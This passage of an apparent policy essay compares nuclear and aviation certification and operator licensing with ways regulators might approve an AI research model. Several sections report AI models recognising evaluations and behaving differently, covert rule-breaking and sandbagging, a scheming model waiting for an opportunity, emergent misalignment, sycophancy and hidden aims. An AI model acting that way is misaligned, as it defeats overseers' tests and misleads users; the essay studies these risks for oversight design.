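In real use, it may be impossible to tell whether some verdicts were right. The 2026 study describes the same problem with cars. If the software brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, if an AI system warns that a model is scheming and the company shelves the model, nobody can learn from later events whether the warning was right.

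### Systems that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the system would behave the same way outside it. Ordinary software can fail to meet this condition, as when Volkswagen's engineers wrote engine software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But people had to add that function, and an inspector who read the code could in principle find it, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

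In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a study of training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% after it. However, the models often showed what researchers call evaluation awareness, writing in their reasoning that they might be undergoing an evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of this, and more common when they made the models less aware. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

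According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo examined early versions of the model and saw no striking misbehaviour. But the model so often said it was probably being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Suppose a model would make a certain dangerous error only when it thought it was not in a test, and it recognised 90% of tests. Of 3,000 trials, only 300 would reveal anything about that error, and by the formula, 300 clean trials support only a claim that the error rate is at most one in 100. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal anything about the error.

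Evaluators can respond by building tests from real work, or by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic tried suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. But evaluators would also need to know how completely they had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Its written comments give only a lower bound on that awareness, since it may notice a test without mentioning it.

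The most direct solution is to count real work as the trial. A company could let an AI system make judgments on live projects while people made the decisions, then compare its judgments with theirs. Salako and Muhammad's later paper describes a similar proposal for self-driving cars, in which each stage of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger deployment. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's result, because a clean record is a fairly good guide to a short further period. The approach works for cars partly because an early failure, though it may kill people, does not usually end the trial for everyone. It also requires the early work to resemble the later work, and a scheming model could behave well on thousands of minor judgments until one gave it an opportunity to misbehave.

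### A statistical certificate for AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by statistical testing, without looking inside them. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if that bound is below the limit.

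The main example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. A program takes images that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies of each, for instance with added glare or noise, and records the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, directly or after a mathematical transformation, the program can estimate from the curve how often the wrong answer would win, even if it never did in the sample. It then averages the estimates across the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

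This produces a definite claim that others can check, and having the authority publicly state an acceptable failure rate would be better than leaving that choice to the developer. The bell curve also reduces the number of altered copies needed for each image, but it does so by extrapolating, and the evidence for the extrapolation comes from much higher failure rates. In one check on a language model, the method estimated that 94.44% of answers would survive small typing errors, when the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate is close, but its error is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate that Levy and Perl adopt for the braking system.

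The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions about the data, and note that developers can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. They don't do the calculation. To bring the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need

ln(1 / 0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

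or about 500 million times as many trials as the failure-free formula requires. (The target is also a rate per hour, and someone would have to convert it to a rate per image.) For a margin of 1%, about 23,000 images would be enough, so the method is much more plausible for modest claims.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. The certificate covers random variations within the chosen range, but not deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations. Random sampling may miss a narrow set of conditions in which the system fails badly. When the variations are typing errors, a language model's confidence scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Replacing words with synonyms usually works better.

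If an AI researcher had to choose between fixed answers, an evaluator could still use the approach to bound how often rewording would change its verdict. The approach cannot establish that the verdicts are right, because the calculation starts from answers that somebody has already marked as correct.

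## Changes after approval and checks delegated to the manufacturer

A test result or certificate describes the version that evaluators examined. Less than three years after the NRC licensed Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, engineers had altered the software in its core protection calculators to make them perform better. In March 1981, Lipinski, the Argonne engineer who had criticised the unit's tests, wrote to the ACRS that not all of these changes "were in the safe direction", and asked which ones Arkansas Power & Light could make without an NRC review (*Review of Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 Experience with Core Protection Calculators*, 1981).

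### Changes to the Arkansas software

Lipinski gave two examples. One change made the software reject false signs of a broken wire in the circuit that reported the control rods' positions. The other dealt with noise in a signal by reducing a time constant in the calculation that adjusts the reading for how fast it is changing.

A simplified version of such a calculation shows why the second change worried him:

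adjusted reading = reading + time constant × rate of change

Suppose a temperature is 10 degrees below its limit and rising by 1 degree a second. The adjusted reading reaches the limit after 5 seconds if the time constant is 5 seconds, and after 8 seconds if the time constant is 2 seconds. The smaller time constant makes noise less likely to register as a rapid rise, so the plant has fewer false trips, but a real trip comes 3 seconds later. The delay may be acceptable if the safety analysis left enough margin. Lipinski wanted to see the plant's startup report and its procedure for changing software before he decided.

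The NRC's staff had examined that procedure in 1978. According to *Request for Information on the ANO-2 Core Protection Calculator System* (Benaroya, 1978), the company and its supplier had answered the staff's questions satisfactorily at a meeting, but the staff insisted on having the answers in the written procedure. Engineers were to check test results for software errors, but the staff found that the acceptance criteria did not cover design errors, where a program correctly performs the wrong calculation, and asked how the company would detect such errors.

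A larger set of changes came with the plant's second load of fuel in 1981. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1981) describes a new way of calculating the DNBR, the measure of how close the fuel is to overheating, and a new statistical treatment of uncertainty. These and other changes in method gave the plant about 15% more operating margin. The staff could not finish its review before the reactor was due to restart, so in June it limited the plant to 70% of full power. It lifted the limit in July, after raising the company's proposed minimum DNBR from 1.24 to 1.26.

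The minimum had been 1.3, but the two figures are not comparable because the formula for the DNBR had also changed. By the old formula, the DNBR would have fallen to about 1.12 in two of the simulated events. The company explained that the new method had determined when the computers tripped the reactor in those simulations, and that computers designed around the old method would have tripped it sooner. The staff accepted this explanation. It is reasonable, but someone who checked only whether each version had passed its own test would not have known to ask for it.

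The 1981 software also had more "addressable constants", numbers that engineers could adjust at the plant without rewriting the program. The value 1.24 was already built into the software, so the staff imposed its stricter limit by requiring the company to increase one of these constants, which made the computers overestimate the core's power. By the mid-1980s the NRC had also approved the procedure for changing the software, though owners still sent it descriptions of their changes. When the DNBR limit in the licence had to change again, the company needed permission. Campbell (1985) requested it in *Proposed Technical Specifications Change Request*, based on a new study of how fuel rods bend.

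### The American rule on changes

The general answer to Lipinski's question is in section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* lets a plant's owner change the plant without prior approval unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. The owner must ask the NRC first if the change would:

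- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding
- depart from the methods of evaluation used in the plant's safety analysis.

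The last criterion would apply to a change like the new DNBR formula, unless the results were essentially the same or more conservative, or the NRC had already approved the method for that use.

The owner applies these criteria itself. It must keep a written explanation of why each change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. NRC (2018) guidance calls the rule a threshold for regulatory review and "not a determination of safety". The owner is supposed to use its own engineering to establish separately that the change is acceptable.

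Regulators have changed the threshold for prior approval of digital equipment more than once. In 1992 the NRC's staff proposed requiring it for essentially every digital replacement of safety equipment, because software might fail in ways the original analysis had not considered. The staff retreated after comments from industry. NRC's *Use of NUMARC/EPRI TR-102348, Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (1995) allowed owners to make simpler replacements without prior approval, though the NRC expected that new digital protection systems would probably still need review. An owner who was unsure only how much better the new equipment would be could go ahead, but one who was unsure whether it would be more or less safe had to apply for approval.

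At that time a change needed review if the probability of an accident "may" increase. The present wording, "more than a minimal increase", dates from the rewrite that the Federal Register (1999) published. It spares the NRC many trivial applications, but small increases can add up. The rule compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes the earlier ones. If 20 successive changes each made a malfunction 5% more likely, the total would be

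1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times the original likelihood, although each step might have looked minimal.

The 2018 guidance lets an owner use the design, the quality of the development process and experience in service to argue that a software failure is unlikely enough to leave out of the evaluation. It does not extend this to replacing a reactor protection system. NRC inspectors had also found inconsistencies in how owners carried out and documented their engineering evaluations. A newer set of rules for reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, includes a criterion on whether a change would make a previously insignificant sequence of events significant to the plant's overall risk.

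### How MCAS grew on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a function changes during certification and the regulator's understanding of it becomes outdated. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

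MCAS at first operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed a similar handling problem at low speed. In 2016 Boeing dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed.

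With the g-force condition gone, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Five seconds after the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS would activate again if the reading was still high. Two full activations without correction moved the stabiliser 5 degrees, roughly its whole nose-down range.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and kept that classification for the more powerful version. Aviation rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a standard that one sensor can be good enough to meet, but they do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. The classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and countering it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September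 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser but had not reproduced the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

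MCAS met its requirements in both crashes, moving the stabiliser by the specified amount as often as the specification allowed. As with the ground spoilers at Warsaw, the mistakes were in the requirements, which relied on one sensor and did not limit repeated activation, and in the assumption about pilots that had made those requirements seem acceptable.

The MAX had a conventional software error too. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later update. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. The NRC, by contrast, had learned of the penalty-factor error at Arkansas within days and could press for an earlier correction than the company had planned.

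### What the FAA had delegated

Under an FAA programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who reviewed designs on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit.

There is a practical case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA also used its flexibility to delegate as intended, keeping more plans at the start and handing them over as it gained confidence.

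The FAA gained confidence in MCAS while the function was still changing. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion of MCAS, but key certification engineers did not. A review by ten aviation authorities, including the FAA and EASA, concluded in October 2019 that the certification documents never presented MCAS as a complete function. An engineer could therefore have read one of those documents and found nothing alarming. The review also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans were adequate.

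Boeing also had a reason to make the change look small. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX. According to notes of a 2013 meeting obtained by the House committee, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's pilot-training group about the expansion of MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

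The FAA's response to the first crash was also weak. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life. The agency had already reminded pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and others had done so. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA approved it in November 2020.

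The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who unduly pressure those employees can be penalised. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and update that information as the design changes. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human reactions before it delegates findings on critical design features. These rules address the failures over MCAS quite directly, but they still depend on the manufacturer recognising that something is critical and reporting it.

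### Recalling an approved update

In late 2025 regulators had to reverse a change they had approved. On October 30 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 15 people, and diverted to Tampa. Airbus traced the problem to one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, and announced on November 28 that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft.

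The same day, EASA issued an emergency directive barring affected aircraft from carrying passengers until airlines had corrected them, and the FAA followed. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to restore, while others needed new hardware. By December 1, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still had to be corrected.

The order came 29 days after the incident, and airlines carried out nearly all of it in about three more days. They could act this quickly because flight recorders had captured what happened, airlines knew which software version each aircraft carried, and an older version worked. Boeing had no such version for the MAX. But EASA and the FAA had approved the A320 update too, and nobody recognised the danger until passengers were hurt.

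An AI company can replace a model on its own servers faster than an airline can update an aircraft. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. Undoing research done by a faulty model would be harder. If the model had spent a month judging experiments or writing training data, people would have to find every conclusion that relied on it and every model trained on its output. If the company had published the weights, it could not recall the copies.

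### How small a change can matter

Three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. The NRC took about five months to review the Arkansas changes of 1981. If a regulator took that long to review each new model, a company that trained one every two or three months would always be waiting for at least one approval.

Changes much smaller than a new model can also affect behaviour. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages during a 16-hour period after the company changed the instructions and code around the model. xAI said the cause was unrelated to the underlying language model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans,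 while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

This makes the criteria in section 50.59 hard to apply. An engineer who changes one pressure limit can usually work out which events the change affects. Nobody could have worked out the effects of the insecure code by reading the 6,000 examples. Giving a model a new tool can matter just as much, even if its weights stay the same, because a model that could only write recommendations might now be able to start a training run.

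### Three rules for changing an AI researcher

A regulator could re-approve every version, approve a range of changes in advance, or approve the developer's process for making changes. The rules would treat common changes roughly as follows:

| Change | Re-approve every version | Approve a range in advance | Approve the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions | Regulator reviews | Company proceeds if agreed tests pass | Company decides |
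| New tool | Regulator reviews | Regulator reviews unless the range includes it | Company decides |
| Fine-tuning on new data | Regulator reviews | Company proceeds within limits on data and scores | Company decides |
| Newly trained model | Regulator reviews | Regulator reviews | Company decides, probably with more checks |

Re-approving every version would let the regulator catch faults that its tests can detect, but faults the tests overlook, such as a flawed requirement, would pass every time. A reviewer of ordinary software can save time by concentrating on the parts that changed, as the NRC did in 1981. Training can alter every weight in a network, leaving no unchanged part to set aside. While a corrected version waits for approval, a company may have to keep using one with a known fault. The 70% power limit at Arkansas suggests a compromise in which a new version could do less important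 tasks, or work under closer human supervision, until its review is complete.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves ranges of changes to some medical AI in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to do this. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the cases in a test set the developers have never used for training. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours too, it would generally have to apply again. Engineers at Arkansas could likewise adjust the addressable constants only within limits that the NRC had accepted.

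This would suit an AI system that improves benchmark scores, but it would miss side effects nobody had thought to measure. A plan that allowed fine-tuning on code but tested only code quality would have accepted the model that Betley and colleagues produced. It could also permit a slow decline unless the regulator compared each version with the first approved one as well as the previous one. A permitted range is useful only if someone can define its limits. A limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped Boeing from expanding MCAS without another review, but nobody has a comparable unit for an AI system's judgment.

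Approving the process would be the quickest option. The FDA piloted a similar approach from 2017 to 2022, assessing software companies themselves so that their products might need less review. Nine companies took part, including Apple and Roche. The agency concluded that it could not fully implement the approach under its existing legal powers, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether it would have been safe.

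The 737 MAX is better evidence of what this rule would miss. The developer decides how important a change is and has a commercial reason to call it minor. An AI company would also be tempted to delegate much of this assessment to AI systems, perhaps including the one it wanted to change. The 2020 reforms would help with the human part of this. A regulator could approve the people who act for it inside a company, protect them from pressure and check the main assumptions before delegating anything. But with an AI researcher, so many of the assumptions would be new that the regulator might find little it could safely delegate at first.

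Whichever rule it chose, a regulator would need a way to treat changes whose effects nobody could predict. The NRC said in 1995 that an owner who does not know whether a change makes the plant more or less safe has to apply for approval. Under that approach, a company would have to apply for almost every newly trained model. It might still be able to correct a spelling mistake in a report template without applying, or move the same weights to faster computers once tests had shown that the answers stayed the same.

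## How reactor operators and pilots are licensed to use judgment

Reactor operators and pilots also change after approval as they learn, forget and grow older. The NRC and the FAA rely on periodic checks rather than reviewing each change before the next shift or flight.

Reactor operators and pilots both have to make some decisions that nobody has specified in advance. In an emergency, a nuclear plant's staff may depart from its licence conditions if they can see no permitted action that would protect the public well enough, but a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve. An airline captain may break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

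### Examining a reactor operator

Anyone who works the controls that directly affect a reactor's power needs an NRC licence, except trainees under a licensed operator's direction. A senior operator's licence also lets its holder direct other operators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires the employer to certify that it needs another operator and that the applicant has finished its training. The applicant must pass a medical examination and have carried out at least five significant control movements that affect the reactor's power, in the plant or on a simulator that copies it.

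Industry guidelines set most education and experience requirements. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) found that 15 of 883 recent applicants had qualified to train directly for the senior licence with a "related science" degree, in subjects that included nursing and automotive technology, and that all 15 passed. Preparation takes a long time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2011 whose class had begun preparing nearly two years before the examination.

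The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* divide the examination into three parts:

- **Written paper.** Operators answer 75 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from reactor theory to emergency procedures, and need 80%. Senior operators answer 25 more and need 70% on those as well as 80% overall.
- **Walk-through.** The applicant performs or simulates 15 tasks, most of them in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant. For some tasks the applicant has to switch to an alternative method in the procedures.
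- **Simulator test.** A crew handles two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each.

Examiners grade teamwork too. If an applicant notices a colleague's mistake and doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude that the applicant agreed with it. An applicant who starts to make a mistake loses marks even if a colleague corrects it in time.

Before a scenario begins, examiners identify its critical tasks and decide what counts as failing each one. The NRC's example of a bad standard is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump." An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it, so examiners have to add a lower limit. They define an acceptable result, and the applicant has to work out what is wrong with the plant and what to do about it.

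Plants write most of these examinations, about 93% in the 2016 fiscal year according to the NRC. The agency must approve each one, and its own examiners conduct the walk-through and simulator test. Employees who have seen the questions may not coach the applicants. The NRC delegates work to the plants, as the FAA does to Boeing's unit, but keeps the part of the examination that best shows an applicant's judgment.

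Between April 2022 and June 2024, 97.1% of applicants passed overall. The pass rate was 97.5% on the written paper and 99.7% on the operating test, which consists of a walk-through and a simulator test. *Initial Licensing Examination Performance Since 2007*, an older NRC tally, lists 4,631 passes and 357 failures, a pass rate of about 93%. The rates are probably this high because employers choose whom to put forward, and a plant has little reason to choose someone it expects to fail.

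### Keeping the licence

A reactor operator's licence covers only the plant named in it. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the employer. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again.

Reactor operators have a medical examination every two years. They also continuously repeat a requalification programme of up to two years, which includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Under the standard programme, they practise responding to losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater every year, and to rarer problems, such as a failed protection channel, every two years.

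The Code of Federal Regulations also requires plants to keep testing the simulator and to correct differences from the real plant. If trainees use the simulator for their five control movements, it must model the reactor's most recent load of fuel. An experienced operator who moves to a comparable plant can ask the NRC to waive the examination but must still learn the new plant's procedures.

### Licensing an airline pilot

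Both captains and first officers at American airlines need an airline transport pilot certificate. Applicants must normally be at least 23, have 1,500 hours of flight time, and pass a written test and a flight test. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees with 1,000. Pilots also need a type rating for the model they fly, such as the Boeing 737. The rating involves training and a test on that model, usually in a simulator. New airline pilots then fly ordinary passenger flights under a supervising pilot, generally for about 25 hours on a jet.

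Captains must hold a first-class medical certificate and renew it every year, or every six months from the age of 40. Under the FAA's traditional programme, a captain takes a proficiency check every year and another check or a simulator session about six months later. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

The right amount of experience is less settled than these figures suggest. Congress required the 1,500 hours after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, although both pilots had more hours than that. In Europe, a pilot can become an airline co-pilot through a course of about 240 hours, many of them in simulators, but needs 1,500 hours to qualify as a captain.

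### What the examiners take for granted

The failure-free formula used earlier for software gives 95% confidence only that an applicant who completes all 15 walk-through tasks would fail fewer than about 18% of such tasks. No regulator would accept a protection computer on that evidence. The examination can be this short because examiners already know a great deal about people.

Regulators who license reactor operators and pilots assume that candidates have common sense. No exam question tests whether an operator told to watch a gauge would look up if the room caught fire. Regulators also expect abilities to generalise in familiar ways, so that someone who can handle a small coolant leak on the simulator, and explain each step, will probably cope with a slightly larger one. People often fail because of tiredness, distraction, drink or forgetting, and regulators have rules for each of these.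 For example, reactor operators must take part in drug and alcohol testing, and pilots have limits on their duty hours.

Examiners also rely on the applicant remaining the same person. The licence isn't transferable, and the operator who passes in June will bring much the same memories and character to work in July. Operators and pilots have a stake in the outcome too. A pilot is on the aircraft, and an operator who causes an accident may lose their career, or be prosecuted if they wilfully broke the rules.

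The examination hardly assesses motives. The NRC deals with them partly through separate rules on access to the plant, which require background checks, a psychological assessment and continuing observation of employees' behaviour. Aviation regulators had relied more on pilots' honesty about their health. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had a valid licence and had hidden from his employer that doctors considered him unfit to work. The EU later required airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying passengers for them.

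### Crews, procedures and revocation

Regulators do not expect every licensed person to be good at everything. A plant with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on shift. The operators follow written procedures and check each other's actions. The protection system trips the reactor if they miss a dangerous reading, and they can trip it by hand if that system fails.

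Airline pilots have similar protection because one flies while the other monitors, and both use checklists. This works only if the junior pilot is willing to object. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The rest of the crew knew that fuel was low but did not get the captain to act on it. United then began training crews to challenge each other and to accept being challenged, and other airlines followed.

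If the checks reveal a weak operator, the NRC can order more training before that person returns to work. It can also suspend or revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for breaking the licence's conditions or for any conduct it considers a hazard. Someone who fails the initial examination must wait two months to reapply, six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

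### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, so coolant kept escaping. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

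The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant. Because of the leak, water rose in this tank while the reactor was losing water. The operators' training had stressed never letting the pressuriser fill completely. They saw the level rising, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

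The operators on duty during the Three Mile Island accident were licensed. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. The simulator the operators trained on had not been programmed to reproduce the conditions they faced in the accident. The commission also found that an applicant could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass the examination if their average score was high enough.

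In March 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark on its operator licensing exam from 70% to 80% overall, with at least 70% in every section. It added questions on heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, and began moving part of the exam to simulators. Plants had to put an adviser with engineering training on each shift. They also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure, so that operators could respond before they knew the cause. In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to set rules for simulator training and testing, which the agency put into Part 55 in 1987.

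A typical American reactor later went from several unexpected trips a year to fewer than one. Better operators probably helped, but so did better equipment and maintenance, and the effects are hard to separate.

The NRC has since reversed some of the 1980 changes. In 2021 it ended the separate exam on fundamentals such as reactor theory and thermodynamics, and it now includes about seven of these questions in the main written exam. It has also dropped the general minimum of 70% in each section. An applicant can therefore get all seven wrong and still score 91% if the other answers are right, which resembles the weakness that the Kemeny commission criticised. After a formal dissent within the agency, the NRC agreed to track operators' knowledge of fundamentals until 2027. The first 625 applicants it studied averaged 87.5% on these questions, though 23 got no more than half right.

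### Whether examination results predict performance

The scores at Three Mile Island did not predict how the operators would perform, but one accident cannot show how well scores do in general. That is hard to measure because people who fail the examination do not go on to run reactors. Suppose that scores and later performance have a correlation r of 0.5 among all trainees, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If employers send only the top half to work, the correlation among those who remain is

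r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all trainees. For the top half u is about 0.6, and the correlation drops to about 0.33. A researcher who studied only licensed operators would underestimate how much the examination told employers about trainees in general.

Official reviews mostly examine the licensing process. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) judged the agency's oversight effective and reliable but found gaps in its written guidance. The NRC's own review found two critical simulator tasks that nobody could have failed, one of them because the crew had to complete the task to reach the failure point.

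In the same review, the staff looked for signs of weak knowledge in plants. Of 1,169 inspection findings from 2021 to 2023, 19 involved training, and the staff blamed none on poor knowledge of fundamentals. Inspectors may have missed such weaknesses, however, because the NRC had decided that they needed training to recognise them and provided it only in spring 2023. The staff did connect one event with reactor theory. In December 2022, licensed operators withdrew control rods too far during a start-up and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast the reactor's power could rise.

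The *Pilot Source Study* of 2010 followed about 2,000 new recruits through training at regional airlines. Those who arrived with 500 to 1,000 flight hours were among the best performers, so more hours did not reliably mean better results. The researchers measured success in training, not on later flights. They also came from universities that teach aviation, which benefit if employers value degrees over hours.

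Simulator experiments provide more direct evidence about judgment. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised, including an engine failure on take-off. When the emergencies came as the pilots had practised them, they responded well and similarly. When the emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were worse and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

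Nuclear crews showed a similar pattern at the Halden Project in Norway, where 14 licensed crews dealt with a simulated burst tube in a steam generator. In a simple version, 13 crews isolated the leak within the target time. When a second fault hid the usual radiation signals, only seven did. Later in the harder scenario, seven crews faced a relief valve that was leaking while its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island in 1979. None shut the backup valve within five minutes. That is a strict target, but these crews had training that the Three Mile Island operators lacked.

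Passing an examination seems to be good evidence that people can handle problems they have practised, but weaker evidence that they will recognise those problems in an unfamiliar form. Casner and colleagues recommended making emergencies in training less predictable, so that pilots would have to work out what was happening before responding.

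## Whether an AI researcher is closer to equipment or to a licensed operator

Examiners could take much less for granted about an AI researcher than they do about reactor operators and pilots. A regulator could still plausibly start from either operator licensing or equipment approval.

### What each precedent assumes

The argument for licensing an AI researcher like an operator is that its work is open-ended and cannot be fully specified. Regulators already license people for such work based on how they perform in tests and under supervision. An AI system can also take tests and work under supervision, so a regulator could license it on the same kind of evidence. That conclusion is doubtful, because a good test result may justify less confidence in a machine than in a person.

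An AI researcher is like equipment in that a company manufactures it, chooses what it learns from, can run as many copies as it wants and can change them all at will. Nobody can count on punishment to deter it. These are good reasons to approve one version at a time, control changes and hold the manufacturer responsible. But equipment approval also needs a defined function and evidence that the design performs it, and for open-ended research a regulator would have neither.

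The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, since one describes the job and the other describes whatever does the job.

| Feature of an AI researcher | Operator licensing | Equipment approval |
|---|---|---|
| Its work is open-ended | Fits, because examiners judge performance | Needs a written function |
| It can start under supervision and earn a wider role | Fits | Usually covers a fixed use |
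| It runs as many identical copies | Assumes separate people | Fits, because one approval covers a design |
| Its maker can change it overnight | Assumes that people change slowly | Fits, because approval covers one version |
| Inspectors can copy it, rerun it and look inside | Has no equivalent | Fits, though nobody can fully read a neural network |
| Punishment may not deter it | Relies partly on deterrence | Fits, because the manufacturer answers for it |
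| It may hide its aims | Relies on background checks and a personal stake in the outcome | Relies on finding functions nobody asked for |

### Copies, updates and hidden aims

Suppose that 5% of the candidates who pass a licensing examination are unfit for the work. Among 1,000 people who have passed, about 50 are unfit, and the other 950 have a chance to notice their mistakes. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI model that passed, there is a 95% chance that every copy is fit and a 5% chance that none is, although the expected number of unfit workers is still 50. Suspending one copy's licence would achieve little if the fault was in the weights they all shared. Equipment regulators are used to shared faults, which is why they analyse common-cause failures and can ground a whole fleet.

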